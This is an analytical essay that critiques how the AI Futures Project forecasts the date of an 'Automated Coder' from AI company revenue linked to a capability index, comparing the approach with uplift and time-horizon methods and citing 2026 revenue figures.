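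Lifland and colleagues found that the leading developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. As a formula:

R = R₀ × 10^((ECI − ECI₀)/15)

Here R₀ and ECI₀ are today's values. The forecasters extend the curve and guess the leading company's annual revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. Suppose they guess $680 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, a tenth of that, so the milestone is 15 ECI points away, or one year at 15 points a year. If they guess $2 trillion, it is 22 points away, or about 18 months. Because the curve is exponential, tripling the revenue guess delays the milestone by only about six months.

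Linking revenue to the ECI instead of the calendar lets the forecast respond if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. But we can't tell from past data whether the ECI is the right link. The index has risen steadily, by about 15 points a year, while revenue has grown tenfold a year, so revenue tracks the calendar as well as it tracks the index. Anything else that rose steadily over the same period, such as public familiarity with chatbots, would fit equally well. The fit would be much more informative if the ECI had stalled for a year and revenue had stalled with it.

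Recent revenue fits the formula over half a year but not over shorter periods. If ECI scores rise 15 points a year, revenue should grow 78% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, an average of 89% a quarter. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, when the formula predicted growth of almost 50%.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how companies divide compute between customers and research, and how much profit they make on each answer. They also expected growth to slow, so they assumed median growth of five to seven times a year rather than Anthropic's historical ten. The third quarter's pace is equivalent to slightly under five times a year. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that competition between equally good models can hold revenue down however capable they become. Another trusted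 revenue least of the three methods, saying that much of it comes from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

The group's scenario *AI 2027* provides another check because it predicted both AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. In the group's own scoring from earlier in 2026, cited in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level and uplift only 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. These figures overstate the contrast, because the forecasters have also lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Still, revenue would have been a poor guide to how much the models were helping programmers.

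Public awareness is an even worse guide to capability growth, because models don't improve faster when more people have heard of them. The group had included awareness when it measured how fast reality was following the scenario, but concluded after a reader's comment that perhaps it shouldn't have.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for each method and all three feed into the same model of effective compute. The group also admits that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views. The forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder varied widely, from November 2027 to January 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues.

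They gave uplift the most weight, which seems right, since it measures the ability they want to predict. In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had rejected revenue for forecasting, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. None of the simple methods that Lifland and colleagues list in their November update uses revenue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects more broadly that if we extrapolate any fast-growing company's revenue far enough, the company takes over the world economy, and we can explain why that won't happen only if we understand the business. For AI, that means knowing how the technology will develop, which is what the forecast was supposed to establish.

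Revenue is more useful for predicting how much compute companies will be able to afford. The link is direct, and using it doesn't require guessing how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. It still requires a revenue forecast, which is also difficult. When a reader asked in April what OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning by the end of the year, Kokotajlo and colleagues had no confident answer.
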